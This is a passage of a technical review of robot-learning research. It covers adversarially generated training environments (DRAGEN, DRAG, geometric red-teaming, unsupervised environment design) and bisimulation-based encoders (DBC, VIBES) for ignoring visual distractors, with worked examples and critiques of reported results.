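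Fixing the average distance makes the condition also bring inputs with equal values together, at least in the limit. Each pair's difference in value is at most L times its distance, so L can't fall below the average difference divided by the average distance. At that minimum, every distance is exactly proportional to the difference in value, so inputs with equal values land on the same point. DRAGEN's latent-norm term has a similar but looser effect, because it discourages distance without fixing it.

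Going all the way to that limit would be a mistake when generating mugs. One mug may have a cost of 0.5 because its handle is narrow, and another because its body is too wide for the gripper. If both had the same latent, the decoder could not tell them apart and the search would lose one of two ways to make a mug harder. Merging the red and blue mugs, which also have equal costs, would do no harm, but a single number per mug is not enough to distinguish the two cases. The one-way condition therefore seems safer because it keeps different kinds of difficulty apart, although it leaves some colour information in the latent space.

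### Relevance follows the current policy

The colour changes in Ren and Majumdar's pendulum experiment probably fade partly because of the latent space itself, since the encoder retrains on the costs of each round's policy.

Suppose an early policy has a cost of 0.6 on green backdrops and 0.2 on otherwise identical blue ones, perhaps because it has learned to find the landmark by its contrast with blue. To predict these costs accurately, the encoder must place green and blue at least 10 units apart in the latent space. The predicted cost rises from blue to green, so gradient ascent produces greener backdrops. Training on these makes the policy less sensitive to colour, so that its cost is now 0.22 on green and 0.20 on blue. When the encoder and predictor train again, green and blue need to be only half a unit apart, so the latent-norm term can draw them together.

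A fixed distance in the latent space therefore covers different environments in different rounds. At first, five units might change a backdrop's colour halfway from blue to green. Later, when colour no longer affects the policy and the whole range of colours fits into a small region, the same distance might change the colour much more.

Because the costs depend on the policy, they can be the same for every mug. If an untrained policy fails on every mug at a cost of 1, the predictor learns to give them all the same cost, and only reconstruction and the latent norm shape the space. The same happens if the policy always succeeds and the cost records only success or failure. This is a good reason to use the friction-based cost in the grasping experiments. Two mugs that the robot lifts successfully can still have different costs if one is close to slipping, and the search can move towards that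 one.

A property can also become relevant late in training. If a policy picks mugs up by the rim, its cost doesn't depend on the width of the handle, so the search isn't pushed to vary handle width. If the policy later learns to grasp mugs by the handle, its cost starts to depend on that width. The predictor can learn this in the next round, but only if the training set still contains handles of different widths. The reconstruction term helps because it has kept handle width in the latent throughout training.

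### Applying the worst case to the encoder itself

DRAGEN searches for worst-case environments when it trains the policy, but it trains its encoder and decoder to minimise the average loss over the training set. If only 2 of 100 mugs have narrow handles, those two contribute little to the average, so the decoder may reconstruct them badly. The search then can't reliably produce variations of those mugs.

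*Imagine Beyond!* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2025) applies DRO to training the latent space. Its method, DRAG, has a different purpose from DRAGEN despite the similar name. The agent receives no external task. It sets its own latent goals, tries to reach them, and should learn to reach any state of its environment.

The encoder and decoder form a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which maps each image to a distribution over latents and keeps that distribution close to a standard normal distribution. A random draw from the standard normal then usually decodes to a plausible image. In RIG, the earlier method that DRAG builds on, the agent draws such a latent as its goal, stores the images it sees on the way, and trains the VAE on them. This loop can get stuck because the VAE mostly learns the places the agent visits often, so random goals decode to those places and send the agent back to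 them. In one maze, RIG never got past the first U-turn.

DRAG gives each stored image xᵢ a weight rᵢ, with an average weight of 1. An adversary chooses the weights that make the VAE's loss as large as possible, minus a penalty λ for uneven weights, and the VAE then trains on the weighted images. If ℓᵢ is the loss on image i, the exact solution is

rᵢ ∝ exp(ℓᵢ / λ)

An image with a loss of 3 gets about 7.4 times the weight of an image with a loss of 1 if λ is 1, but only 1.2 times if λ is 10. As λ grows without limit, the weights become equal and the method becomes RIG.

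Castanet and colleagues show that this exact solution is equivalent to an existing method, Skew-Fit. Skew-Fit often escapes the bottleneck, but it is unstable because small changes in the loss can change the weights abruptly. DRAG instead computes the weights with a neural network that learns 500 times more slowly than the VAE, so that similar images get similar weights. Neither method improved when the researchers used ten samples instead of one to estimate each image's loss, so they conclude that DRAG is stable because its weights vary smoothly, not because its loss estimates are more accurate.

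The experiments compared the methods on four mazes and a simulated robot arm that starts out stuck between walls, with six runs per method in each environment. Agents trained with DRAG reached an average of 80% of evenly spread test goals, while those trained with RIG stayed below 60% even with the best of four more sophisticated ways of choosing goals. The choice of λ is less clear, because values between 10 and 100 worked best in the paper's ablation but its table of settings lists 0.01.

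DRAG's adversary is weaker than DRAGEN's in that it can only reweight images the agent has already seen, as with any KL set around a finite sample, so new images have to come from the agent's exploration. More importantly for a task-relevant latent space, the weights depend on how badly the VAE models an image, not on task cost. Images with a television playing in the background would be hard to model and could get large weights, even though the television doesn't affect where the arm can go. The experiments don't test this, because the maze images differ only in the position of a red dot and the robot scenes have no moving background.

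DRAG's latent distances don't follow the task either. Castanet and colleagues acknowledge that straight-line distance in the latent space often doesn't match the environment's layout, for example when a wall separates two points. They reward the agent only for coming within a set distance of its goal, which avoids part of the problem.

One of their comparisons, which bears more directly on DRAGEN, tests a goal-selection method called SVGG. It uses a learned predictor of success, much like a cost predictor, to favour goals that the agent reaches about half the time. Adding SVGG to DRAG clearly improved the results. With RIG, however, it did worse than methods that simply seek out unfamiliar goals, because the VAE represented poorly explored places so badly that the predictor tended to class them as too hard. A predictor of success or cost can only direct training towards situations that the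 latent space represents well. For DRAGEN, this suggests giving extra weight to the rare narrow-handled mugs when training the encoder and decoder, before searching for harder versions of them.

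## Do policies trained on environments generated from the latent space generalise better?

Ren and Majumdar tested DRAGEN on swinging up a pendulum and on grasping objects. On both tasks, its policies usually did better in unfamiliar environments than policies trained on random variations, though often only slightly. For each method, they trained ten policies in simulation with different random seeds and averaged the results.

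### The pendulum experiments

On the pendulum task, a score of 0 corresponds to a pendulum that hangs still, and 1 to the performance of a policy that receives the pendulum's true state instead of images. In the first experiment, the 200 training backdrops had elliptical landmarks of normal size and position, while the landmarks in the four test sets were closer to the centre, farther from it, smaller or larger. The comparison methods altered the training images with random noise, either independent in each pixel (Gaussian) or in smooth, cloud-like patterns (Perlin).

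| Method | Training | Closer | Farther | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGEN | 0.858 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.761 | 0.740 |
| Perlin noise | 0.798 | 0.350 | 0.495 | 0.638 | 0.678 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.892 | 0.357 | 0.499 | 0.699 | 0.681 |
| No added images | 0.892 | 0.359 | 0.517 | 0.714 | 0.669 |

DRAGEN did best on all four test sets, but it recovered only a small part of the performance lost on them. Without added images, performance fell by 0.533 when the landmark was closer to the centre, and DRAGEN regained 0.073 of that, or 14%. It regained 16% for farther landmarks, 26% for smaller ones and 32% for larger ones.

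The second experiment used white handwritten digits on a black background. Ren and Majumdar trained separate policies for each of seven digits on 200 images from the MNIST dataset and tested them on the USPS dataset, in which the handwriting is more cursive. They also removed parts of DRAGEN's loss one at a time. The version without the cost-prediction term had no gradient to follow, so it moved latents in random directions, by roughly the same amount as DRAGEN. The averages below combine the results for the seven digits.

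| Method | Digit 6 | Average of seven digits |
|---|---|---|
| DRAGEN | 0.842 | 0.727 |
| Without the Lipschitz term | 0.789 | 0.662 |
| Without cost prediction | 0.755 | 0.681 |
| Without the latent-norm term | 0.751 | 0.670 |
| Perlin noise | 0.750 | 0.683 |
| No added images | 0.733 | 0.666 |

Averaged over all seven digits, removing the Lipschitz term does the most harm of the three removals, although it seems to do the least on digit 6. Without the term, the policies are on average no better than those trained without any added images, so searching for hard environments helped here only when training also limited the slope of the predicted cost. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the latent space matters, at least on this task.

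The version without cost prediction is harder to interpret because it changes two things at once. Its latent space is no longer shaped by the task, and its search is no longer directed. Taking random steps in DRAGEN's full latent space would show how much each change contributes, but Ren and Majumdar don't report that comparison.

The results also depend heavily on the target ascent, the rise in predicted cost at which the search stops. Performance was about 0.78 with a target of 5% or 10% of the range of predicted costs, peaked at 0.842 with a target of 20%, then fell to 0.654 at 40% and 0.514 at 50%. Ren and Majumdar attribute the fall to generated environments that were too difficult and made training unstable. They describe this as a test on digit 6 in the text but on digit 3 in the table's caption. The caption is probably wrong, because the value at 20% matches the digit 6 result exactly.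 If so, the two highest targets did worse than adding no images (0.733). Someone who sets the target without access to the test environments could easily make the policy less robust.

Neither experiment tests robustness to new colours. The landmark backdrops had random colours in both training and testing, and the digits were white on black. In an extra test on digit 3, Ren and Majumdar gave the training and test images randomly coloured backgrounds. DRAGEN scored 0.715 and Perlin noise 0.627. On black backgrounds, Perlin noise had been slightly ahead, 0.797 to 0.787. The researchers suspect that Perlin noise helps on black backgrounds by adding structure to the white digit, and that colour weakens this effect. But DRAGEN's score also fell, by 0.072, so its policies did not simply ignore the irrelevant colour.

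Ren and Majumdar judged by eye, from sample images from different rounds, that DRAGEN's search shifted from colour to the landmark's size and position. They did not measure how much of each movement in the latent space went into changing the colour.

### Grasping simulated and real objects

For grasping, Ren and Majumdar used 255 synthetic objects for training and 205 for testing. The main baseline was *domain randomisation*, which draws training environments at random from ranges or rules that a person has set, here by joining random simple shapes into new objects. Another baseline added objects from EGAD, a dataset that covers many levels of complexity and grasping difficulty but consists mostly of unrealistic shapes.

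DRAGEN's policies earned a reward of 0.877 in the middle of three test settings (apparently a friction coefficient of 0.4), compared with 0.831 for policies trained with EGAD objects, 0.814 with domain randomisation and 0.748 without added objects. Surprisingly, DRAGEN also did best on the training objects, scoring 0.911 against 0.890 without added objects, while the other two methods scored lower than training without added objects. Ren and Majumdar suggest that DRAGEN's objects form a better curriculum. Training on slightly harder versions of real objects may also teach the policy more about the originals than training on strange shapes does.

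They then tried three policies per method on a real arm with 40 common objects:

| Method | Success of the three policies |
|---|---|
| DRAGEN | 0.975, 0.975, 0.95 |
| EGAD objects | 0.925, 0.90, 0.90 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 |
| No added objects | 0.85, 0.85, 0.825 |

If each policy tried each object once, DRAGEN's policies failed 4 times in 120 attempts, compared with 12 failures for domain randomisation and 19 without added objects. The ranking is consistent, but the gap between DRAGEN and domain randomisation is only two or three objects per policy, and every policy was tested on the same 40 objects. One of these, a wooden cube nearly as wide as the gripper, caused failures in all three groups.

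These results do not show that the latent space separated shape from colour, because the grasping encoder receives only points on the object's surface, without colour. The hardware results support training on harder variations of realistic shapes, but Ren and Majumdar ran no ablations on this task, so random movements in an ordinary autoencoder's latent space might have worked nearly as well. The pendulum ablations suggest they would not have, but those tests used only images of digits.

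### Deforming an object without a latent space

A search for difficult objects can also work directly on the mesh. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) mark some points on the surface as handles and others as anchors, and compute a smooth deformation that moves the handles while holding the anchors still. A person chooses the handles, or a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, proposes them. The search tries many deformations in simulation, keeps those on which the policy does worst, and varies them again. It uses the simulated outcome directly, so it needs neither an encoder nor a cost predictor.

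The worst deformations the search found for 22 household objects cut a pretrained grasping system's success rate by an average of 76% relative to the original objects. Random deformations of the same handles, without the step-by-step search, still cut it by 65% in the worst cases, so most of the drop comes from trying many deformations and keeping the worst. When Goel and colleagues limited how far the handles could move on average, the drop was still 58%.

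Such figures can exaggerate the damage, because the shape with the lowest measured success may have scored low partly through bad luck. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), a benchmark of generated training environments for four-legged robots, simulates 2,000 environments in which the robot makes four attempts each and has a true success rate of 0.5. The worst quarter have a measured success rate of 0.19, because by chance the robot fails all four attempts in one environment in sixteen and three of the four in a quarter of them. Choosing the worst quarter from one set of attempts and scoring them on another gives 0.49, close to the true rate.

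Goel and colleagues made this kind of fresh measurement by testing their shapes on real robots, which confirmed that the weaknesses were real. They 3D-printed two deformed USB plugs and made 40 attempts to insert each. Success fell from 90% with the original plug to 22.5% and 55%. On a separate grasping task, with 20 attempts per object, success fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver.

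Goel and colleagues then fine-tuned the insertion policy in simulation on each deformed plug together with the original. Without further training on the real robot, success rose from 22.5% to 90% on the first deformed plug and from 55% to 82.5% on the second. After training on the first deformed plug, success on the original plug fell from 96% to 87.5% in simulation and from 90% to 85% on hardware, although they describe performance on it as preserved. The hardware difference is only two attempts in 40.

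Each fine-tuned policy was trained and tested on the same deformed plug, so the results show that fine-tuning can repair a known weakness, but the policy might still fail on a plug it was not trained on. DRAGEN's experiments instead test whether training on generated shapes helps with objects the policy has never seen.

With direct deformation, a person or model still has to choose what should vary. On a drawer-opening task, deformation handles chosen by a person led to a 99% drop in success, compared with 62% for those chosen by the vision-language model. In DRAGEN, the learned latent space determines what varies, so nobody has to identify the important parts of each object.

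### Making environments hard but solvable

A method that simply maximises cost has an incentive to produce objects that no gripper could lift. DRAGEN limits this through its target ascent and by starting from existing objects. *Unsupervised environment design* (UED), a line of research on automatically generated training environments, more often maximises *regret*:

regret of π in E = best achievable reward in E − reward of π in E

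If a good policy would lift a narrow-handled mug 90% of the time and the current policy lifts it 30% of the time, the regret is 0.6. If no policy could lift the mug, the regret is zero, so the generator gets no reward for producing it, as *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) points out.

Nobody knows the best achievable reward, so methods estimate regret. PAIRED, which introduced UED, trains a second policy and estimates regret as the difference between the two policies' rewards. A *teacher* network learns to build environments in which this difference is large. It adds one part at a time, such as the next wall of a maze, and gets feedback on the environment's usefulness only once it is complete.

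*CLUTR* (Azad, Gur and colleagues, 2022) gives the teacher a learned latent space instead. It trains a variational autoencoder on randomly generated environments, then freezes it. The teacher picks a single latent, and the decoder produces the whole environment from it. A teacher that places blocks one by one can describe the same four-block wall in 24 ways, one for each order of the blocks. *CLUTR* removes these duplicates by sorting the blocks before training the autoencoder, so that each wall has one description.

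In a simulated racing task, policies trained on random tracks were tested on 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. CLUTR's return was 10.6 times PAIRED's with the standard regret estimate, with which PAIRED did very badly, and 82% higher than PAIRED's with a better estimate. In 16 unfamiliar mazes, CLUTR's solve rate was 45% higher than PAIRED's with the standard estimate and 35% higher with the better one. On the racing task, its return was also 38% higher than domain randomisation's, but 14% lower than that of Robust PLR, which generates tracks at random and replays those with high estimated regret. Choosing well among random environments can therefore help policies generalise more than using a learned generator.

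Azad and colleagues also found that CLUTR's racing performance fell by 29% with the standard estimate when they let the regret objective change the decoder during policy training. They attribute this to instability, because the meaning of a latent shifts while the teacher is learning to choose latents. The result probably doesn't carry over directly to DRAGEN, even though DRAGEN retrains its encoder and decoder every round. DRAGEN keeps the reconstruction term, fits a new cost predictor each time, and searches without a long-lived teacher. CLUTR's success is also weak evidence about the value of task-relevant distances, because its latent space contains no information about the policy's performance, and nearby latents stand for environments with similar parameters.

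Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, replace the teacher with a diffusion model trained on random environments. Their method, ADD, steers each step of noise removal towards higher estimated regret. In principle, it samples environments with probability proportional to

exp(ω × regret)

where ω (omega) sets the strength of the steering. With ω = 5, a mug with a regret of 0.6 is about 20 times as likely to appear as one with a regret of zero. Every environment keeps some probability, which preserves variety. When the policy changes, ADD retrains only an *environment critic*, a network that predicts the range of rewards the policy would earn in an environment. The critic plays much the same role as DRAGEN's cost predictor, but it feeds an estimate of regret instead of cost. Chung and colleagues report better results than earlier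 UED methods in unfamiliar mazes and for a simulated two-legged walker on rough ground.

ADD estimates regret as the gap between the policy's best predicted outcomes and its average one. If the policy drops a narrow-handled mug every time, all its predicted outcomes are the same, so the estimated regret is zero whether or not another policy could lift the mug. ADD therefore favours environments in which the policy sometimes succeeds. That probably helps learning, but ADD can miss the policy's most consistent failures.

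Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, that existing estimates of regret fail to identify challenging environments. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe a problem that would remain even if the estimates were exact. In some environments, no policy may be able to reduce regret without increasing regret in others. If these environments have the highest regret, the generator keeps producing them, and the policy stops improving in environments where it still could.

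### Staying close to the environments that matter

Solvable environments can still teach the wrong behaviour. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with mazes in which moss tends to grow near the goal and lava far from it. The agent sees only the neighbouring squares, so its best strategy is to follow the moss. A generator that places tiles at random produces many solvable mazes in which moss doesn't indicate where the goal is, or even leads away from it.

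DRED trains a variational autoencoder on 512 mazes that follow the rule, then creates new ones by decoding points between the latents of two existing mazes. It accepts a new maze only if the agent has solved it at least once. At first the agent trains mostly on the original mazes, and the share of generated ones rises gradually.

On 2,048 held-out mazes, DRED's return was 1.2 times that of the next best method. On 448 unusual mazes that still followed the rule, it solved twice as many as domain randomisation, the next best method. On mazes with nine times the area, it solved three times as many as the next best method. The methods that generated mazes without reference to the original set did badly even on the original 512, so they had trained the agent for a different task rather than merely failing to generalise.

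The autoencoder accounts for only part of DRED's advantage. When Garcin and colleagues replaced it with small random edits to existing mazes but kept the gradual mixing, the method still beat every other except full DRED. Performance fell considerably when they also removed the gradual mixing, so keeping the original environments prominent early in training was also important.

DRAGEN has no such schedule. After 30 rounds, the original 200 landmark backdrops make up about 9% of the training set and the original 255 objects about 6%. If the decoded objects became unrealistic, the policy would spend most of its training on them. The high reward on the training objects suggests that this did little harm in the grasping experiment, but it could do more with a worse decoder.

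### When is a learned latent space worth its cost?

Hand-set parameters are often the better choice when they exist. An engineer who knows that handle width matters, and whose simulator can change it, can train on every width from 10 to 40 millimetres, even if all the mugs in the dataset have wide handles. Colour and width are also separate from the start, because each has its own setting. Garcin and colleagues note that well-tuned domain randomisation far outperforms UED methods that train a generator but don't store and replay environments.

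A learned latent space is more useful when nobody can list the parameters, as with the meshes of realistic objects, or when the parameters depend on each other, as the moss and the goal do. But it is limited by its training data. An autoencoder trained only on wide-handled mugs cannot reliably produce a narrow handle. Ren and Majumdar acknowledge that DRAGEN learns its possible variations from the dataset, and suggest combining it with variations that a person specifies.

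A model trained on a very large dataset can also fail on unfamiliar objects. Goel and colleagues added a pretrained image model to make the shapes of their deformed meshes more plausible. It made almost no visible difference on 15 varied objects. But on a USB plug, it distorted the connector that the anchors were supposed to hold still, moving it over 60 times as far from the original as the simpler method did. They suspect the image model had seen few such plugs.

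The decoder also limits how fine the variations can be. Ren and Majumdar found that low reconstruction error is essential for generating good images, and they name the autoencoder's inability to produce finer variations as a limitation. This could matter a great deal for grasping, since the decoder may smooth away the millimetre differences in a handle gap that determine whether a grasp succeeds.

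Simulation time was a smaller burden in the DRAGEN experiments. DRAGEN took 3 hours on the pendulum task, compared with about 2 for the random alterations. On the grasping task it took 6 hours, compared with 4 for training without added objects and 8 for domain randomisation, which spent time checking how its simple shapes overlapped. But the number of simulations grows with the training set. By the last round of grasping, DRAGEN had to re-evaluate nearly 4,000 objects, each with up to ten attempts at different levels of friction.

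Ren and Majumdar first tried one attempt per object, recording only success or failure, but the search failed to produce diverse, task-relevant changes in shape. They expect an even finer measure of cost to improve the results further but require more simulation. The extra simulation could become the main obstacle on tasks where each attempt takes minutes. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) addresses the same bottleneck in UED by training the teacher partly on synthetic data from a generative model, so that the teacher needs fewer runs of the actual policy.

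## Can rewards and dynamics tell an encoder what to discard?

DRAGEN's encoder uses one number per mug, the policy's cost, to learn which differences between mugs matter. A policy that acts on camera images needs a latent at every time step, but its encoder also has more to learn from, because each step yields a reward and shows how the scene responded to an action. Bisimulation uses both the rewards and the responses, so in principle an encoder can learn to ignore a background without anyone labelling it as background.

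### From equivalent states to distances

A *bisimulation relation* sorts states into groups. Two states can share a group only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability. Because the second condition concerns groups rather than individual states, states that differ only in background can share a group. If an arm is in the same pose in front of a kitchen or a garden, a given command moves it to the same next pose in either place. The next two images still differ in background, but they again belong to one group.

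Exact groups are fragile, since a reward of 0.501 instead of 0.500 is enough to separate two states. A *bisimulation metric* instead measures how far two states are from being equivalent. The original version takes the worst case over all actions, which is impractical for robots with continuous actions. Many later methods use the on-policy version that Castro proposed, which counts only the current policy's actions:

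d(s₁, s₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ W(P₁, P₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the policy's average rewards in the two states, P₁ and P₂ are the distributions over next states, and γ is the discount factor. W is again the Wasserstein distance, but the distance between individual states is now d. This makes the definition circular, but it still has a single solution. If we start with d = 0 for every pair and apply the formula repeatedly, the distances converge to that solution because γ is below 1.

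If the policy acts the same way with the arm in front of either background, the rewards are equal and the next two states again show one pose in front of two backgrounds. With γ = 0.9, this gives d = 0 + 0.9d, whose only solution is d = 0.

Suppose the arm is wiping a table and earns 0.1 less at every step with a greasy cloth than with a clean one. Then d = 0.1 + 0.9d, so d = 1. Applying the formula repeatedly from d = 0 gives 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on towards 1. The values of the two states, meaning their discounted future rewards, also differ by 1. Castro proved that the difference in value under the policy is never larger than d, so states with a small d between them have similar values.

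Differences in reward count for less the later they occur. If oil on a mug's handle makes the robot lose a single reward of 1 five steps from now, the oily and clean mugs are 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, apart. If the loss comes after 50 steps, the distance is only about 0.005, and an encoder could easily fail to separate the two mugs.

DRAGEN's Lipschitz condition only pushes latents apart, whereas a bisimulation metric also specifies which states should be close together. But the on-policy version of the metric still changes with the policy, as the cost test does.

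### Training an encoder to match the distance

Zhang and colleagues turned the metric into a training method, *Deep Bisimulation for Control* (DBC). Its encoder places latents so that the distance between any two of them equals the bisimulation distance between the states behind them. For a pair of recorded observations with latents z₁ and z₂, the loss is

( ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ W₂(P̂₁, P̂₂) )²

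The first term is the L1 distance between the current latents, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. The other two terms form the target. P̂₁ and P̂₂ are Gaussian distributions over the next latents, predicted by a learned dynamics model. W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula for Gaussians. If the two Gaussians have the same spread, it is the straight-line distance between their means. The target stays fixed during each update, so the encoder can reduce the loss only by moving z₁ and z₂.

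At each training step, DBC draws a batch of recorded transitions, shuffles a copy to form pairs, and updates the policy, the encoder and the dynamics model in turn. DBC has no decoder, so the encoder doesn't have to retain the background for reconstruction.

The loss only approximates the metric, partly because it uses the actions the robot happened to take. If the same arm pose occurs twice in a batch with different actions, the predicted next latents differ, so the target is above zero even though the state is the same.

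In simulated control tasks without distractors, SLAC, which learns by reconstructing images, generally did best. When Zhang and colleagues played natural videos behind the robot, DBC did substantially better than the other methods. DBC also worked with natural videos after training only with coloured circles drifting behind the robot.

On a simulated highway with other traffic, weather and changing light, DBC drove 179 metres on average. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learned directly from the images, drove 123 metres, and DeepMDP, which learns a latent by predicting rewards and next latents, drove 107. DBC reached 100 metres in 24% of episodes, SAC in 12% and DeepMDP in 17%. But DBC's crashes were harder than DeepMDP's, and each method had only three training runs.

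### When the distances explode or collapse

*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) shows that DBC's approximations can break the metric. One problem is that DBC measures distance between current latents with L1 but uses the straight-line distance (L2) inside W₂. The two cloths from the earlier example should be a distance of 1 apart. If their latents differ in one coordinate, L1 and L2 agree and the result is correct. If the difference is spread evenly over four coordinates, L2 is half of L1, so the equation becomes d = 0.1 + 0.45d, which gives d ≈ 0.18. The distance then depends on how the encoder arranges the latent as well as on the task.

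A learned dynamics model can do more damage. If it predicts next latents that are 20% further apart than they should be, then d = 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.2d = 0.1 + 1.08d. This has no positive solution, so every update pushes the latents further apart. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong call this *embedding explosion* and observed it on a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The true metric can't grow like this because, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, no two states can be more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 apart. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong therefore keep every latent, including the predicted ones, inside a ball of radius 5.

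The opposite failure, *collapse*, occurs when rewards are rare. If transitions are deterministic, the average distance between states is 1/(1 − γ) times the average difference in their rewards, or 10 times for γ = 0.9. When half the states give a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing, two random states differ by 0.5 in reward on average, so their average distance is 5. When only one state in a hundred gives a reward, the average distance falls to about 0.2. If the policy has never found a reward, every distance is zero, so an encoder that maps all images to one point fits the metric perfectly. The policy then can't tell states apart, which makes it even less likely to find a reward.

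Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong add two remedies. One is an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus for reaching states whose latents the dynamics model predicted badly. This bonus creates reward differences that the metric can use, and it encourages exploration. The other is an *inverse dynamics* task, in which a small network predicts the robot's action from the latents before and after it. This task preserves information about what the robot controls without requiring the encoder to keep backgrounds the robot can't affect. However, it doesn't make the encoder keep information about relevant things outside the robot's control, such as the position of a target.

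They made the cart-pole task much harder by shrinking the range of angles that earns a reward to 1% of its usual size. SAC could solve this version and DBC could not, but limiting the size of DBC's latents was alone enough to match SAC. When they added random numbers as distractors, SAC failed too, while DBC with both the limit and intrinsic rewards still worked. On two image-based tasks with natural videos, the repaired method clearly beat DBC but was only slightly more sample-efficient than SAC.

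The on-policy definition can also assign zero distance to states that need different actions. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. In the first, the policy chooses with equal probability between action 0, which earns 0, and action 1, which earns 1. In the second, it chooses with equal probability between action 0, which earns 0, and action 2, which earns 1. Both states have an average reward of 0.5, so their distance is zero, although a different action earns the reward in each. If an encoder merged them, the policy could not choose correctly in both.

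The revised metric compares individual rewards before averaging. Of the four equally likely pairs of actions, two have a reward gap of 1 and two have a gap of 0, so the average gap is 0.5. This separates the states, but the same calculation also gives a gap of 0.5 between the first state and itself, and therefore between two images of it with different backgrounds. As written, the definition no longer assigns distance zero to images that differ only in irrelevant ways, unless the policy is close to deterministic. The training loss partly avoids this by comparing state-action pairs, so two identical pairs have no reward gap.

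The revision also lets the relative weight of immediate rewards and next states change during training. The 2025 paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested it on two earlier bisimulation methods, MICo and SimSR, each added to the image-based algorithm DrQ-v2. The original versions each did worse than DrQ-v2 alone on seven of nine tasks. With the revision, one beat DrQ-v2 alone on eight tasks and the other on all nine. These results come from only three runs per bisimulation method. They show that the revised metric helps learning, but not that it helps an encoder discard backgrounds, because the tasks had no added distractors.

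### From distances to sufficiency

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids target distances. Its method, VIBES (Variational Inference for Bisimulation-based Encoded States), tests whether a latent contains enough information to predict the reward and the next latent. This replaces the world-model objective in Dreamer, a family of methods that train a policy on sequences generated by a learned world model. Dreamer trains its latents to reconstruct the camera image.

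VIBES trains the encoder and world model to maximise the sum over time steps of

log p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − log q(z_t | history) + log p(r_t | z_t, a_t)

The last term measures *reward sufficiency* and is high when the latent and the action are enough to predict the reward. The first two terms measure *dynamics sufficiency* by comparing two predictions of the next latent. The dynamics model p receives only the previous latent and action. The *adversary* q, a separate network, receives all earlier images, actions and latents. If the adversary predicts better, the previous latent was missing information that helps predict the next one.

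If an arm has to catch a ball and the latent contains the ball's position but not its speed, the adversary can infer the speed from earlier images. It might then give the actual next latent a probability density of 8, while the dynamics model gives it 2. The first two terms then add up to ln(2/8), or about −1.4. If the encoder also stores the speed, both predictors can assign a density of 8 and the penalty disappears.

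The adversary learns to predict the next latent as well as it can, while the encoder and dynamics model learn to close the gap. The two sides alternate single updates, and the adversary uses three times the encoder's learning rate so that it stays close to its best possible prediction. On a task with a running robot, the gap shrank about fifteenfold during training but never closed.

Freed and colleagues connect this objective to bisimulation in three results:

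- If the history adds nothing to the latent's predictions of the reward and the next latent, then grouping together the histories that the encoder treats alike gives a bisimulation relation. The proof also requires that the distribution of latents reveals which groups they came from, which holds for the Gaussian encoder in VIBES.
- If some encoder and world model can achieve this exactly, then every global maximum of the objective achieves it too. For this to yield a bisimulation relation, the training data must cover all histories and actions.
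- In every case, the objective equals C − Δ − M. C is a constant, Δ is the information that the history holds about the reward and next latent but the latent lacks, and M is the prediction error of the world model. Maximising the objective therefore reduces missing information and prediction error together.

The second result describes an ideal that VIBES can't reach. The VIBES encoder adds Gaussian noise to each latent, so any latent value could have come from any history, and exact sufficiency would require every history to give the same rewards. The third result still applies, and Δ can be small if the encoder places different situations far apart relative to the noise. But nobody can measure Δ directly, and Freed and colleagues do not show how much reward a policy loses for a given Δ.

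### A latent that keeps everything is also sufficient

Freed and colleagues stress that none of these results implies that the encoder discards anything. A relation that puts every history in its own group is also a bisimulation relation, because it never equates two different histories. An encoder that kept every detail of every image would satisfy both sufficiency conditions.

Suppose a train passes behind the arm that is catching the ball. If the latent contains the train's position but not its speed, the adversary again predicts better than the dynamics model. The encoder can remove the penalty by also storing the train's speed or by leaving the train out. Both latents are *sufficient*, but only the second is close to *minimal* (a minimal latent contains nothing the task doesn't need). The sufficiency conditions don't favor the second latent over the first.

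In VIBES, the pressure to leave the train out comes from a narrow bottleneck. The encoder outputs 50 numbers whose squares add up to 1, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each. Because the encoder can't enlarge the latent to drown out the noise, the latent can carry only a limited amount of information. The usual formula for a channel with Gaussian noise puts the maximum at

50 × ½ log₂(1 + 0.02 / 0.0001) ≈ 191 bits

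per time step, where 0.02 is the average square of each number and 0.0001 is the variance of the noise. A raw colour image of 84 by 84 pixels takes about 169,000 bits.

The bottleneck is less strict than this comparison suggests. If training uses only four background videos, 2 bits can identify the video and 7 more can identify one of 128 frames, so an efficient code for the background would fit easily. The policy also receives a running summary of earlier latents, so it isn't limited to 191 bits. Encoders probably don't find such efficient codes, but the capacity limit alone doesn't guarantee that they discard the background.

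The world model's error M probably adds some pressure to discard distractors. If the latent contains the train, a fairly small dynamics model has to predict its movement, and any mistakes lower the objective, so leaving out the train helps. The same pressure could remove relevant things that are hard to predict, but only if the resulting loss in Δ is smaller than the gain from avoiding prediction mistakes. Freed and colleagues do not formalise the bottleneck's effect, so the evidence that VIBES discards distractors has to come from experiments.

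### Results with moving distractors

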